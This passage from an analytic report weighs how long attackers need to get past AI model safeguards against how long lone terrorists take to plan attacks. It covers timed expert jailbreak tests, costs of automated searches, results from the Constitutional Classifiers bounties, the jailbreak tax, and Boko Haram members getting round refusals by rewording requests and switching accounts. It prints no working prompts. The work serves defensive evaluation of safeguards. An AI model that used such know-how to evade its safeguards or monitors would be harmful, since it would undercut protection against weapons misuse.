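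Deaths from lone-actor terrorism are also heavily concentrated. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, counted 72 attacks in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014, of which only 24 killed anyone. Breivik's attack caused 77 of the 195 deaths, almost 40%. Palombi and Gomis describe him as an outlier with unusual organisation, discipline and patience, and many of the other attackers as grossly incompetent, including a bomber in Stockholm who killed only himself.

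Long preparation alone does not explain the deadliest attacks. Among those in Lindekilde and colleagues' sample who carried out an attack, autonomous attackers killed an average of 10.3 people each and volatile attackers killed 2. But McVeigh's bomb, which he and Nichols prepared in about seven months, caused most of the deaths behind the higher average. Palombi and Gomis found that attackers with firearms carried out only a third of the attacks in Europe but caused almost 90% of the deaths. None of the attackers who used only explosives killed anybody else. Most plotters would gain little by taking on a harder weapon, which may be one reason so few do.

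CNA (2025), a US research organisation, cites a 2022 assessment by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security that lone actors are the deadliest domestic extremist threat. The two agencies expected the threat to last partly because lone actors can get weapons easily. That reasoning applies to gunmen who need no help from a model. An attacker whom a biological safeguard must stop has chosen a much slower method, and may be more patient than a gunman or unaware of how long the work will take.

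Freeman, Schuurman, Lindekilde and their colleagues report no separate planning times for chemical or biological plots, and neither does the National Institute of Justice. Schuurman and colleagues mention only that some lone actors have shown interest in such weapons. The only durations we have come from individual cases such as Aum's, which are far too few to give a median or to show how common patient plotters are.

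### Poor secrecy and leaked plans

Most lone actors are bad at keeping secrets. Schuurman and colleagues found that only 26% took steps to hide their plot and only 24% tried to hide their weapons or bomb materials. Before the attack, 86% told others of their extremist views, 58% gave the impression of being involved in something suspicious, and 26% revealed a specific plan. Researchers call such disclosures leakage. On average, most kinds of leakage began years before the attack, while threats to the intended victims came about five months before. These averages have the same weaknesses as the planning times, and a person who voices extreme views years in advance may not yet have a plot to reveal.

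A longer project gives other people more time to notice it. If the chance of discovery were 5% each month, a figure chosen only for illustration, a two-month plot would have a 90% chance of staying hidden and a two-year plot only 29%. Building weapons that require equipment, materials and repeated trials also gives neighbours and suppliers more to notice. Few lone actors move this work somewhere remote; only 11% of those Schuurman and colleagues studied acquired a separate place for it.

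The patient, autonomous attackers gave the authorities more time to find them, but they were not clearly stopped more often. Lindekilde and colleagues found that 65% of autonomous attackers and 60% of volatile ones carried out their attacks, which is no real difference in a sample of 33. Both types leaked their views about equally often. The authorities already knew of 80% of the volatile attackers while they were plotting, but only 48% of the autonomous ones, probably because more of the volatile ones had committed serious crimes.

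People who notice something often don't report it. In the FBI study of active shooters, 56% leaked an intention to commit violence, and according to Silver and colleagues no bystander reported this leakage to the police. The police received reports of some worrying behaviour in 41% of cases. Friends, relatives and colleagues usually spoke to the shooter, and in 54% of cases at least one person who noticed worrying behaviour did nothing. A separate FBI study covers 52 attacks by lone offenders in the United States between 1972 and 2015. According to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism*, bystanders had worried about the attacker's behaviour in every case, but someone else knew of his research, planning or preparation in only 25%.

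A plotter who asks an AI model for help also reveals something to the company that runs it. Only 6% of the lone actors studied by Schuurman and colleagues took steps to protect their data, and some left bomb-making manuals in plain sight. If today's plotters are equally careless, some will ask incriminating questions from accounts in their own names, which would make them easier to ban or report. But most of the lone actors in the study were active before 2011, so their habits are weak evidence of how people behave with a chatbot.

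The most dangerous plotters may also be the most careful. Schuurman and colleagues single out Breivik and Ted Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to victims in the United States for years, as men who took secrecy seriously and avoided leaks. Both planned for years. A developer that watches for careless users' mistakes could catch most plotters and still miss someone like Breivik or Kaczynski, so it can't rely on detection to make up for a jailbreak that takes only a few hours to find.

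## Timed tests by expert evaluators and automated search

A plotter who avoids detection still has to get past the safeguard itself. Some evaluators measure how hard that is by timing an expert's search for a universal jailbreak, and others by adding up the cost of an automated search. The experts took from ten minutes to a little over seven hours. The cheapest automated search cost less than $100 per jailbreak.

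### What the fortyfold increase measures

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart by having an expert look for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on each. On the older model, the expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak, and the model then complied with 98% of the requests. On the newer model, the expert worked for over seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak, which succeeded 89% of the time. AISI describes this as a fortyfold increase in effort.

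The seven hours include the time spent finding a jailbreak, but the ten minutes do not, because the expert used a public one. AISI does not report how long its expert would have needed to find a new jailbreak for the older model, so the safeguards may have improved by much less than a factor of forty. The ratio is still relevant to attackers, because they will also look for public jailbreaks first. In its risk report of early 2026, Anthropic treats publicly known universal jailbreaks as a threat in their own right.

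One success is also weak evidence of the average. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single time of seven hours is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere between about two hours and 277. With an average of 1.9 hours, one expert in forty would still take seven hours or more, and with an average of 277 hours, one in forty would succeed within seven. AISI's record of breaking every system it has tested makes the upper end implausible, but the lower end is quite possible.

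The percentages measure only whether the model complied. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. Accuracy is the smaller worry, since AISI found that its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The test did not measure whether a novice could act on the answers, or how much longer a novice would need to find the jailbreak.

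### Minutes in one domain, hours in another

The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the type of request. Davies reported in December 2025 that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times also vary widely between companies. His team broke some recent models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. AISI reports a time of 20 minutes for an open-weight model.

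AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack, so more capable models are not reliably harder to break. Companies have concentrated on biology, where they can also block more without annoying legitimate users, because fewer harmless requests resemble the dangerous ones. Protection can also vary within a single category of misuse, and AISI's testers got direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

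Most of the plotters in the case histories used guns or bombs. AISI does not specify which requests took ten minutes, but if they included requests about explosives, the safeguards would have delayed someone like McVeigh by minutes, compared with hours for someone like Endo.

### Newer models and other units of effort

By 2026, at least one company had extended strong protection to cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify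 the final version.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, counted in units of an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single chip would need about 80 years for that. At an illustrative rental price of $1 an hour, the search would cost $700,000, more than twenty times the budget of the novice whom Clymer and colleagues describe. This comparison overstates what an attacker would need to spend, because a developer wants to find as many jailbreaks as possible so that it can block them, while an attacker can stop at the first one that works.

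OpenAI measured attacker effort in attempts when it tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker that talks to the model, adapts to its answers and tries again. With a budget of fifty attempts, for example, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers that protect the model in public use.

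Counting attempts has an advantage over counting hours because the result does not depend on how fast the attacker works. It also matches how account bans work. If a company bans a user after twenty suspicious attempts, the relevant figure is an attacker's chance of succeeding within twenty attempts.

A refusal rate is harder to interpret. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer in eight requests. Real attempts are not independent, because a jailbreak that fails once will often fail again. The comparison may also exaggerate the progress, because OpenAI notes in the system card that attackers wrote its fixed set of test prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so those models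 were bound to do worse on them.

OpenAI is less worried about one harmful answer than about a stream of them. It expects that a novice trying to make a known pathogen would keep probing the model and would need repeated, tailored help when steps went wrong. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the novice down. OpenAI calls this view a hypothesis, and Endo's years of unexplained failure are consistent with it. If it is right, the effort needed to keep a jailbreak working matters more than the effort needed to get a first answer, but most results in the table measure only the latter.

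| Model | Tester | Domain | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older of two leading models | AISI expert | Biology | 10 minutes, with a public jailbreak | 98% compliance |
| Newer of the two, six months later | AISI expert | Biology | Over 7 hours | 89% compliance |
| One model, two domains | Davies's team | Biology; other harmful requests | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak in both |
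| Recent models from different companies | Davies's team | Biology | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Universal jailbreak in each |
| An open-weight model | AISI experts | Not specified | 20 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI experts | Cyber | 6 hours | Worked on every request supplied |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, automated | Not specified | Over 700,000 chip hours | Jailbreaks found, then used to improve the safeguards |
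| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Cyber | A set of test requests; not timed | 91.5% refused |

### A price in dollars

FAR.AI measures effort in money. Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques, most adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

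Testing all of these combinations on the full set of 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the team worked in rounds. In the first round, each combination faced eight requests in each of five domains and advanced in a domain if it worked on at least four. In the second, it had to work on at least half of 24 new requests, and in the last, on at least 54 (75%) of all 72 requests in the domain. The first round discards few good jailbreaks, since one whose true success rate is 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing it.

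The grading is a bigger source of error. Three automated graders judged every answer, and when the team checked them against human judgements of 600 answers, they had missed 24% of the harmful ones overall and 33% in biology. If the graders missed a third of the harmful answers from every jailbreak, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% in biology and fall short of the threshold. The misses are evidently not spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. But finding no universal jailbreak in biology is still weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11%. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but argue that this does not change how the models rank.

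The average costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro cover jailbreaks that worked in any of the five domains. An attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak for a particular domain would pay more, as the estimates in the table show.

| Model | Random search, successes in 1,000 | Expert's choices, successes in 500 | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
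|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so the widely different headline prices reflect the other domains. Finding one for chemical weapons cost at most a few hundred dollars on the two weaker models.

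These prices cover only the fees for querying the model, not the risk of a ban or the labour of building the toolkit. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in sixteen worked in at least one domain. At 40 requests per combination, an attacker who copied the first round would send more than 600 plainly harmful requests before he could expect a success. If the company watches for such requests, he may run out of accounts long before the fees become a problem.

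### What zero successes can prove

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that Timm and colleagues calculate from having found no universal jailbreaks. If a share *p* of all possible combinations would work as universal jailbreaks, the chance that *N* randomly drawn combinations all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of zero successes solves (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

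With 1,000 failures, *p* is at most about 0.3%, or one combination in 334, so someone who drew combinations at random would need to test at least 334 of them on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination, a little over $40, gives the bound.

The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly one combination in 334 worked, about a quarter of attackers would find a working one within their first 100 attempts. The dollar figure is also rough, because it is the same for all four models, whether or not the attacker screens combinations cheaply before testing them in full. Screening cut the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak on Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102, so an attacker who screens first might try the same number of combinations for well under $14,200.

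Above all, the calculation covers only random draws from this collection of techniques. The expert's choices from the same collection succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An advantage of that size would reduce 334 attempts to between 13 and 28. The expert found no successful attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and 500 failures suggest that choices like his succeed at most about 0.6% of the time. So these two models resist a skilled person who recombines known techniques, at least when he doesn't tailor them to the model.

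Such a search can miss jailbreaks that experts find. Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. AISI's experts had found one for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours, which would cost $1,200 at an illustrative $200 an hour. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but so may the method, since AISI's experts developed their own attack and Timm and colleagues used a fixed list. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

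### What a jailbroken model can still do

Attackers gain less from the hours they spend on a jailbreak if it makes the model worse at its task. Earlier researchers found such a loss and named it the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it for 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked safeguards in public use. The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and question set.

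More capable models lost less of their performance when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when the researchers let it reason at maximum length. On every question set, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher than the less capable Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to what an attacker would face, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology requests on three protected models. AISI's automated technique from February 2026 got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifier and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. The next best jailbreak got up to 84% through and lowered scores by 10% to 14%. Some of the more elaborate ones also got most requests through but lowered scores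 by about a third. The loss in performance has therefore almost disappeared for an attacker who can run the best automated search, though it may still affect someone who depends on older or cruder jailbreaks.

Losses were larger on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that require recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the question set that needed the most reasoning and 12% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

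Small losses in accuracy compound over a long project. If a jailbreak reduced the chance of a correct answer by 7.7% at every step, the chance of getting twenty steps in a row right would fall by about 80%. With a 2% loss, the amount AISI's technique caused in Opus 4.6, it would fall by a third. An attacker could improve these odds by repeating questions or comparing answers, but a novice would have difficulty telling which answer is wrong.

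Zhu and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, recommend that developers not count on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for the strongest models, because the most effective known attack was also among the least damaging to the model's capability. The study does not show how useful the answers would be to a real plotter, who has no list of options to choose from and may have to describe a failed experiment he does not understand.

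### When the clock stops

The timed tests ended with the first universal jailbreak, so they don't measure how long a second would take after the safeguards are patched. AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI then changed them. A second jailbreak might have taken six minutes, if a small variation on the first still worked, or sixty hours. For someone who needs help for months, the time to find a new jailbreak after a patch matters more than the time to find the first. Evaluators could measure it by timing a new attempt after every patch.

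Testers who find nothing stop when they run out of combinations, money or contracted time. The rule of three also applies to hours, so testers who work for 300 hours without success can conclude with 95% confidence that a jailbreak takes people like them at least 100 hours on average. To show that a jailbreak takes at least 520 hours on average, the total for the part-time, six-month plot imagined earlier, testers as skilled as the plotter would have to work without success for about 1,560 hours, or 39 weeks of full-time work by one person.

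Even that calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour. It may rise as a tester learns how the safeguard reacts, or fall as he runs out of ideas. Only long tests could show which, and none of these lasted nearly as long as a real plot. AISI's expert times all fit within a working day, and Timm and colleagues' two rounds of testing took a week each, while McVeigh and Nichols prepared for 218 days. OpenAI's plan to continue its automated search after release comes closer to that length, but a program that attacks a model for months may not learn from its failures as a person would.

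## Paid bounties and public jailbreak contests

Bounties and contests run for days or months and attract hundreds of people, so they involve far more hours of work than one expert's test. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, from several rounds of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. The totals run to thousands of hours, but the average participant worked for only a few days, and the few who succeeded reported spending 100 hours or less.

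### A prototype that nobody broke

Constitutional Classifiers are named after the "constitution" that Anthropic writes to train them, a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. A model without safeguards generates large numbers of requests and answers that illustrate the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

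For the first bounty, announced in the summer of 2024, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, most of them chosen from about 800 applicants. They count 183 as active, meaning that each person sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got answered.

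None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine reports answered more than six by that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports.

Anthropic could not have sold this prototype because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. The bounty therefore shows that classifiers can withstand many attackers if they also refuse nearly half of ordinary users' requests.

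Sharma and colleagues also excluded one report of an apparent success, in which a software error let the model write up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged its answer. Excluding it makes sense in a study of classifiers, because the classifier had worked, but a plotter could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

Other participants found it easier to fool the grader than the safeguard. Long answers full of the right vocabulary scored well even when they gave little usable instruction. These participants therefore spent some of their hours on fooling the grader, which a plotter has no reason to do.

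### Sixteen hours each

Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" works out to about 16 hours, or two working days, for each of the 183 active participants. The best estimate of 4,720 hours gives an average of 26 hours each, or about three hours a week over two months. The top of the confidence interval gives 41 hours each, about one working week.

The part-time plotter imagined earlier would spend 520 hours, 20 times the average participant's 26, but the participants together spent as many hours as nine such plotters would.

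Some participants surely worked much longer than the average. If the 18 most active had done half of all the work, each would have spent about 131 hours. But even someone who attacked the classifiers 40 hours a week for the whole programme would have reached only about 350 hours.

### The public contest of February 2025

Anthropic next opened a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to anyone from 3 to 10 February 2025. Entrants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours trying, and only 339 of them got past at least one question. The figures Anthropic highlights, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions, cover only those 339.

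The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants answered all eight questions, and one of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues judged another jailbreak borderline, because its finder had to supply parts of one answer himself, and the other two not universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised. Anthropic later wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. It must have meant this contest, because the earlier bounty found none.

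A plotter who obtained all eight answers would not care that his method fell short of Anthropic's definition of universal, so the number of successes that matters to him is closer to four than to one. The borderline case is an exception, because a novice could not have supplied the missing parts.

The 339 entrants spent an average of 11 hours each, or about 3,700 hours in total, and four succeeded. That total is far more time than any successful entrant needed. None of the winners can have worked for more than a week, and allowing for sleep and meals, each probably worked for less than 100 hours.

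The contest found one universal jailbreak and the bounty found none, but that difference is also too small to show which version of the classifiers was stronger. If a crowd needs 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a test of 4,720 hours will still find none about 28% of the time.

All four successes came in the last two of the contest's seven days. If success had been equally likely each day, the chance of that would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, and counting from then raises the chance to about 3%. Entrants may also have shared ideas, so the four successes may not have been independent. Even so, the timing suggests that people improved as they went along, and that one person working for several days achieves more than several beginners splitting the same hours.

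Anthropic made the contest easier than a real attack. Entrants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a plotter could find out only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to attacks as it saw them.

### The successor system

The first classifiers judged a user's request and the model's reply separately, and attackers learned to exploit that separation. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues described a replacement that evaluates the two together. Its first stage, a probe that needs little compute, monitors the model's internal computations as the model writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system bases its decision on both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with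 44% for the prototype.

Sharma and colleagues tested four versions through bounties. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. The last column of the table gives the hours successful participants said they needed.

| Version | Requests by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand requests | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Finder's own hours |
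|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 | 27 on average for the universal ones |
| One classifier for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 | 100 for the universal one |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 | 33 on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 30 |

The first two rows probably come from bounties that Anthropic ran in 2025, because those bounties covered the models that the first two versions protected. Anthropic (2025) invited red teamers to attack updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, for bounties of up to $25,000, and then moved them to Claude Opus 4.

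The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the final version were no stronger than the previous generation, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 requests, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a one-in-three chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The final version is probably stronger than the previous generation, since all three newer versions did better, but the test is too small to show that it is better than the two before it.

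Sharma and colleagues also point out that the final version had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. This is weaker evidence than the rate, because the minimum for a single discovery is just that discovery's time, while the fastest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quick even if the typical one is slow. Sharma and colleagues use the rate as their main measure for a similar reason.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, a crowd like this would need at least 579 hours on average to find one, slightly more than the part-time plotter's 520.

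Experts may still break a system that a crowd could not. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Sharma and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A month after the paper on the final version, AISI announced an automated technique that also got most harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers.

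### Can a crowd's hours stand in for one person's?

Participants spent a combined 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it reported only 30 hours of work. A lone attacker might need about 30 hours if that person succeeded through skill, or closer to 1,736 if they were lucky.

Suppose first that success is mostly luck, so that every hour of work has the same small chance of producing the right idea, whoever is working. A lone attacker would then need about 1,736 hours on average, and a crowd's hours could replace one person's months. The crowd's greater variety may even give it an advantage.

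If success depends mostly on skill, a few people might break the system in 30 hours while most could not do it in a year. The total hours would then mainly reflect how many unsuccessful people the developer invited. Inviting twice as many beginners would raise the total well above 3,000 hours, but the safeguard would be no stronger against the person who broke it.

AISI's results suggest that success depends on skill and not just luck. If every attacker needed 1,700 hours on average, an expert would have about a 0.4% chance of succeeding within seven hours. AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, several of them in under seven hours. They attacked different models under different rules, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but luck alone is very unlikely to explain their record. Developers could settle the question by publishing how often the same people succeed in successive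 bounties.

What attackers learn over time also matters. The person who broke the second version in the table needed 100 hours, about four times the 26 hours that the average participant spent in the first bounty. Anthropic would have missed that jailbreak if everyone had given up after 26 hours.

The finders' own hours have the opposite flaw, because they leave out anyone who found nothing, even after 200 hours. The average of 27 hours for a universal jailbreak on the previous generation therefore underestimates the time that even a skilled new attacker would need. A fairer estimate would include the people who failed, which requires each participant's hours, not just the total.

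### OpenAI's bounties and other programmes

OpenAI's bounties concentrate on biology. Its bounty for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for the user, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. A team that used several jailbreaks to get all ten answers could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept those prizes and required that the attack not trigger the company's moderation system. OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

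OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and admitted only vetted applicants. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6.

| Programme | Dates | Entry | Questions | Top prize | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | Two months, announced summer 2024 | 405 invited | 10 | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid |
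| Anthropic, public contest | 3 to 10 February 2025 | Open to all | 8 | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Until 18 May 2025 | Invited | 8 | $25,000 | Probably the four universal jailbreaks on the previous generation |
| Anthropic, final version | Published January 2026 | Bounty participants | 8 | $35,000 | One high-risk vulnerability, not universal |
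| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Invited and accepted applicants | 10 | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Applications from 23 April, testing until 27 July 2026 | Vetted, with a confidentiality agreement | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, no end date | Accepted applicants, with a confidentiality agreement | Not specified | $50,000 | None in the announcement |

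The GPT-5.5 agreement keeps all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. This keeps working jailbreaks away from novices who would copy them, but outsiders can learn only from OpenAI whether anyone won and how many hours it took. OpenAI could publish those two facts without revealing how an attack works.

OpenAI's rules require jailbreaks to avoid setting off moderation, and a plotter has to do the same because he could lose his account. But he doesn't need a single prompt that works on every question from a fresh chat. He can use a different approach for each question and spend weeks on the hardest one. The GPT-5 rules paid less than half as much for separate approaches as for a single prompt, so they gave people little reason to look for them.

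Some programmes cover other dangers. In 2026, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It also proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because developers and governments have not agreed on one. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models, with a new focus on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

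Claims made outside a bounty are harder to judge, as the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, Anthropic found that some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a bounty with fixed questions and a published grading standard would leave less room for dispute.

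### What a prize pays for

The first bounty paid out about $92,000, excluding nearly $3,000 for surveys, which is roughly $20 for each of the 4,720 hours. The February contest paid $15 an hour counting only the 339 stronger entrants, and at most $5.50 an hour counting everyone. Most participants earned nothing.

A participant who cares only about money should stop once the expected prize no longer covers his time. If his chance of winning is *p*, the prize is *V* and he could earn *w* an hour elsewhere, he should spend at most *pV*/*w* hours. With a 10% chance of winning $15,000 and other work paying $50 an hour, that is 30 hours, close to the average of 26 in the first bounty. These numbers are illustrative, but the hours people spend on a bounty depend on the size of the prize as well as the strength of the safeguard.

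At the same odds, the prize would have to be $260,000 to make 520 hours worthwhile, and more than $1 million for an expert who charges $200 an hour. The highest prize in the table is $50,000.

Skilled people also have better-paid alternatives. OpenAI pays up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. That is more than three times its top prize for a biology jailbreak. Awarding a prize only to the first winner further discourages long efforts, because someone may work for weeks and lose to someone who finishes a day earlier.

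People also attack safeguards for reasons other than money. They began attacking the February system two days before Anthropic offered a prize, presumably out of curiosity or to build a reputation. Others may have joined the bounties mainly for free access to a model. To exclude them, Sharma and colleagues counted requests only from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time.

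Paying by results also affects how good an attack becomes. In the first bounty, participants earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. In later versions they added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached three-quarters, and paid more for universal jailbreaks than for narrow ones. A plotter needs answers that work, so he would have to continue past the point where a bounty hunter gets paid.

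### A fanatic's persistence and a novice's ability

Bounties probably understate how long a fanatic would keep trying. A bounty hunter stops when the odds look poor or better work comes along. Breivik spent about 800 hours on his farm without pay, and Endo carried on through years of failure. None of these bounty programmes gave anyone a financial reason to work that long, so they provide almost no evidence about how safeguards fare after roughly the first hundred hours.

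Real attackers, unlike bounty participants, also risk having their accounts banned. Red teamers sent the final version about 114 requests an hour. At that pace, the 30 hours of red teaming that produced its one high-risk vulnerability would involve about 3,400 requests. If the classifiers refused just 5% of them, the attacker would get about 170 refusals, far more than enough to get an ordinary account banned.

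Results from the same programmes overstate what a novice could do. Anthropic used a model to score applicants to its first bounty on skill, effort and ethics, and admitted those with the highest scores. Most had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bugs full time. Sharma and colleagues also described the system's design to them and told them which of their answers had passed. McVeigh, Breivik and the couple in Cologne had no comparable training, and nobody would have told them which answers were right.

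The February contest gives a rough idea of how less selected people perform. Of the 13,960 who tried, 2.4% got past a single question and 0.03% got past all eight. Most made little effort, since those who passed nothing spent an average of about half an hour. They also chose to enter a jailbreaking contest, so they are probably better at it than the general public.

For an untrained person working alone, the lack of skill probably matters more than the extra time. Most of the people who succeeded did so within tens of hours, so 520 hours is enough for a plotter with their ability. Persistence helps a less skilled plotter only if he can use those months to acquire that ability or to find someone else's jailbreak. A developer could measure how quickly people acquire the skill by hiring beginners by the hour for several months, without giving them a grader, and recording when each first succeeds.

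## What real malicious users and novices do when a model refuses

The jihadist movement Boko Haram made up for its fighters' lack of skill by having outsiders teach them how to get past AI models' refusals. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, learned this from 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her work as the first field study of how an active terrorist organisation uses AI. Far less is publicly known about how lone attackers respond to a refusal.

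### How Boko Haram dealt with refusals

Both of the movement's rival factions used AI, and former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said these tools sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but they considered the refusals manageable. Trained users reworded the request or asked their outside trainers for help. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander told Juelich. The factions kept accounts with several companies, and if a company blocked an account, or the account became risky to use, they moved to another. It's unclear from the interviews how often a refusal made someone switch.

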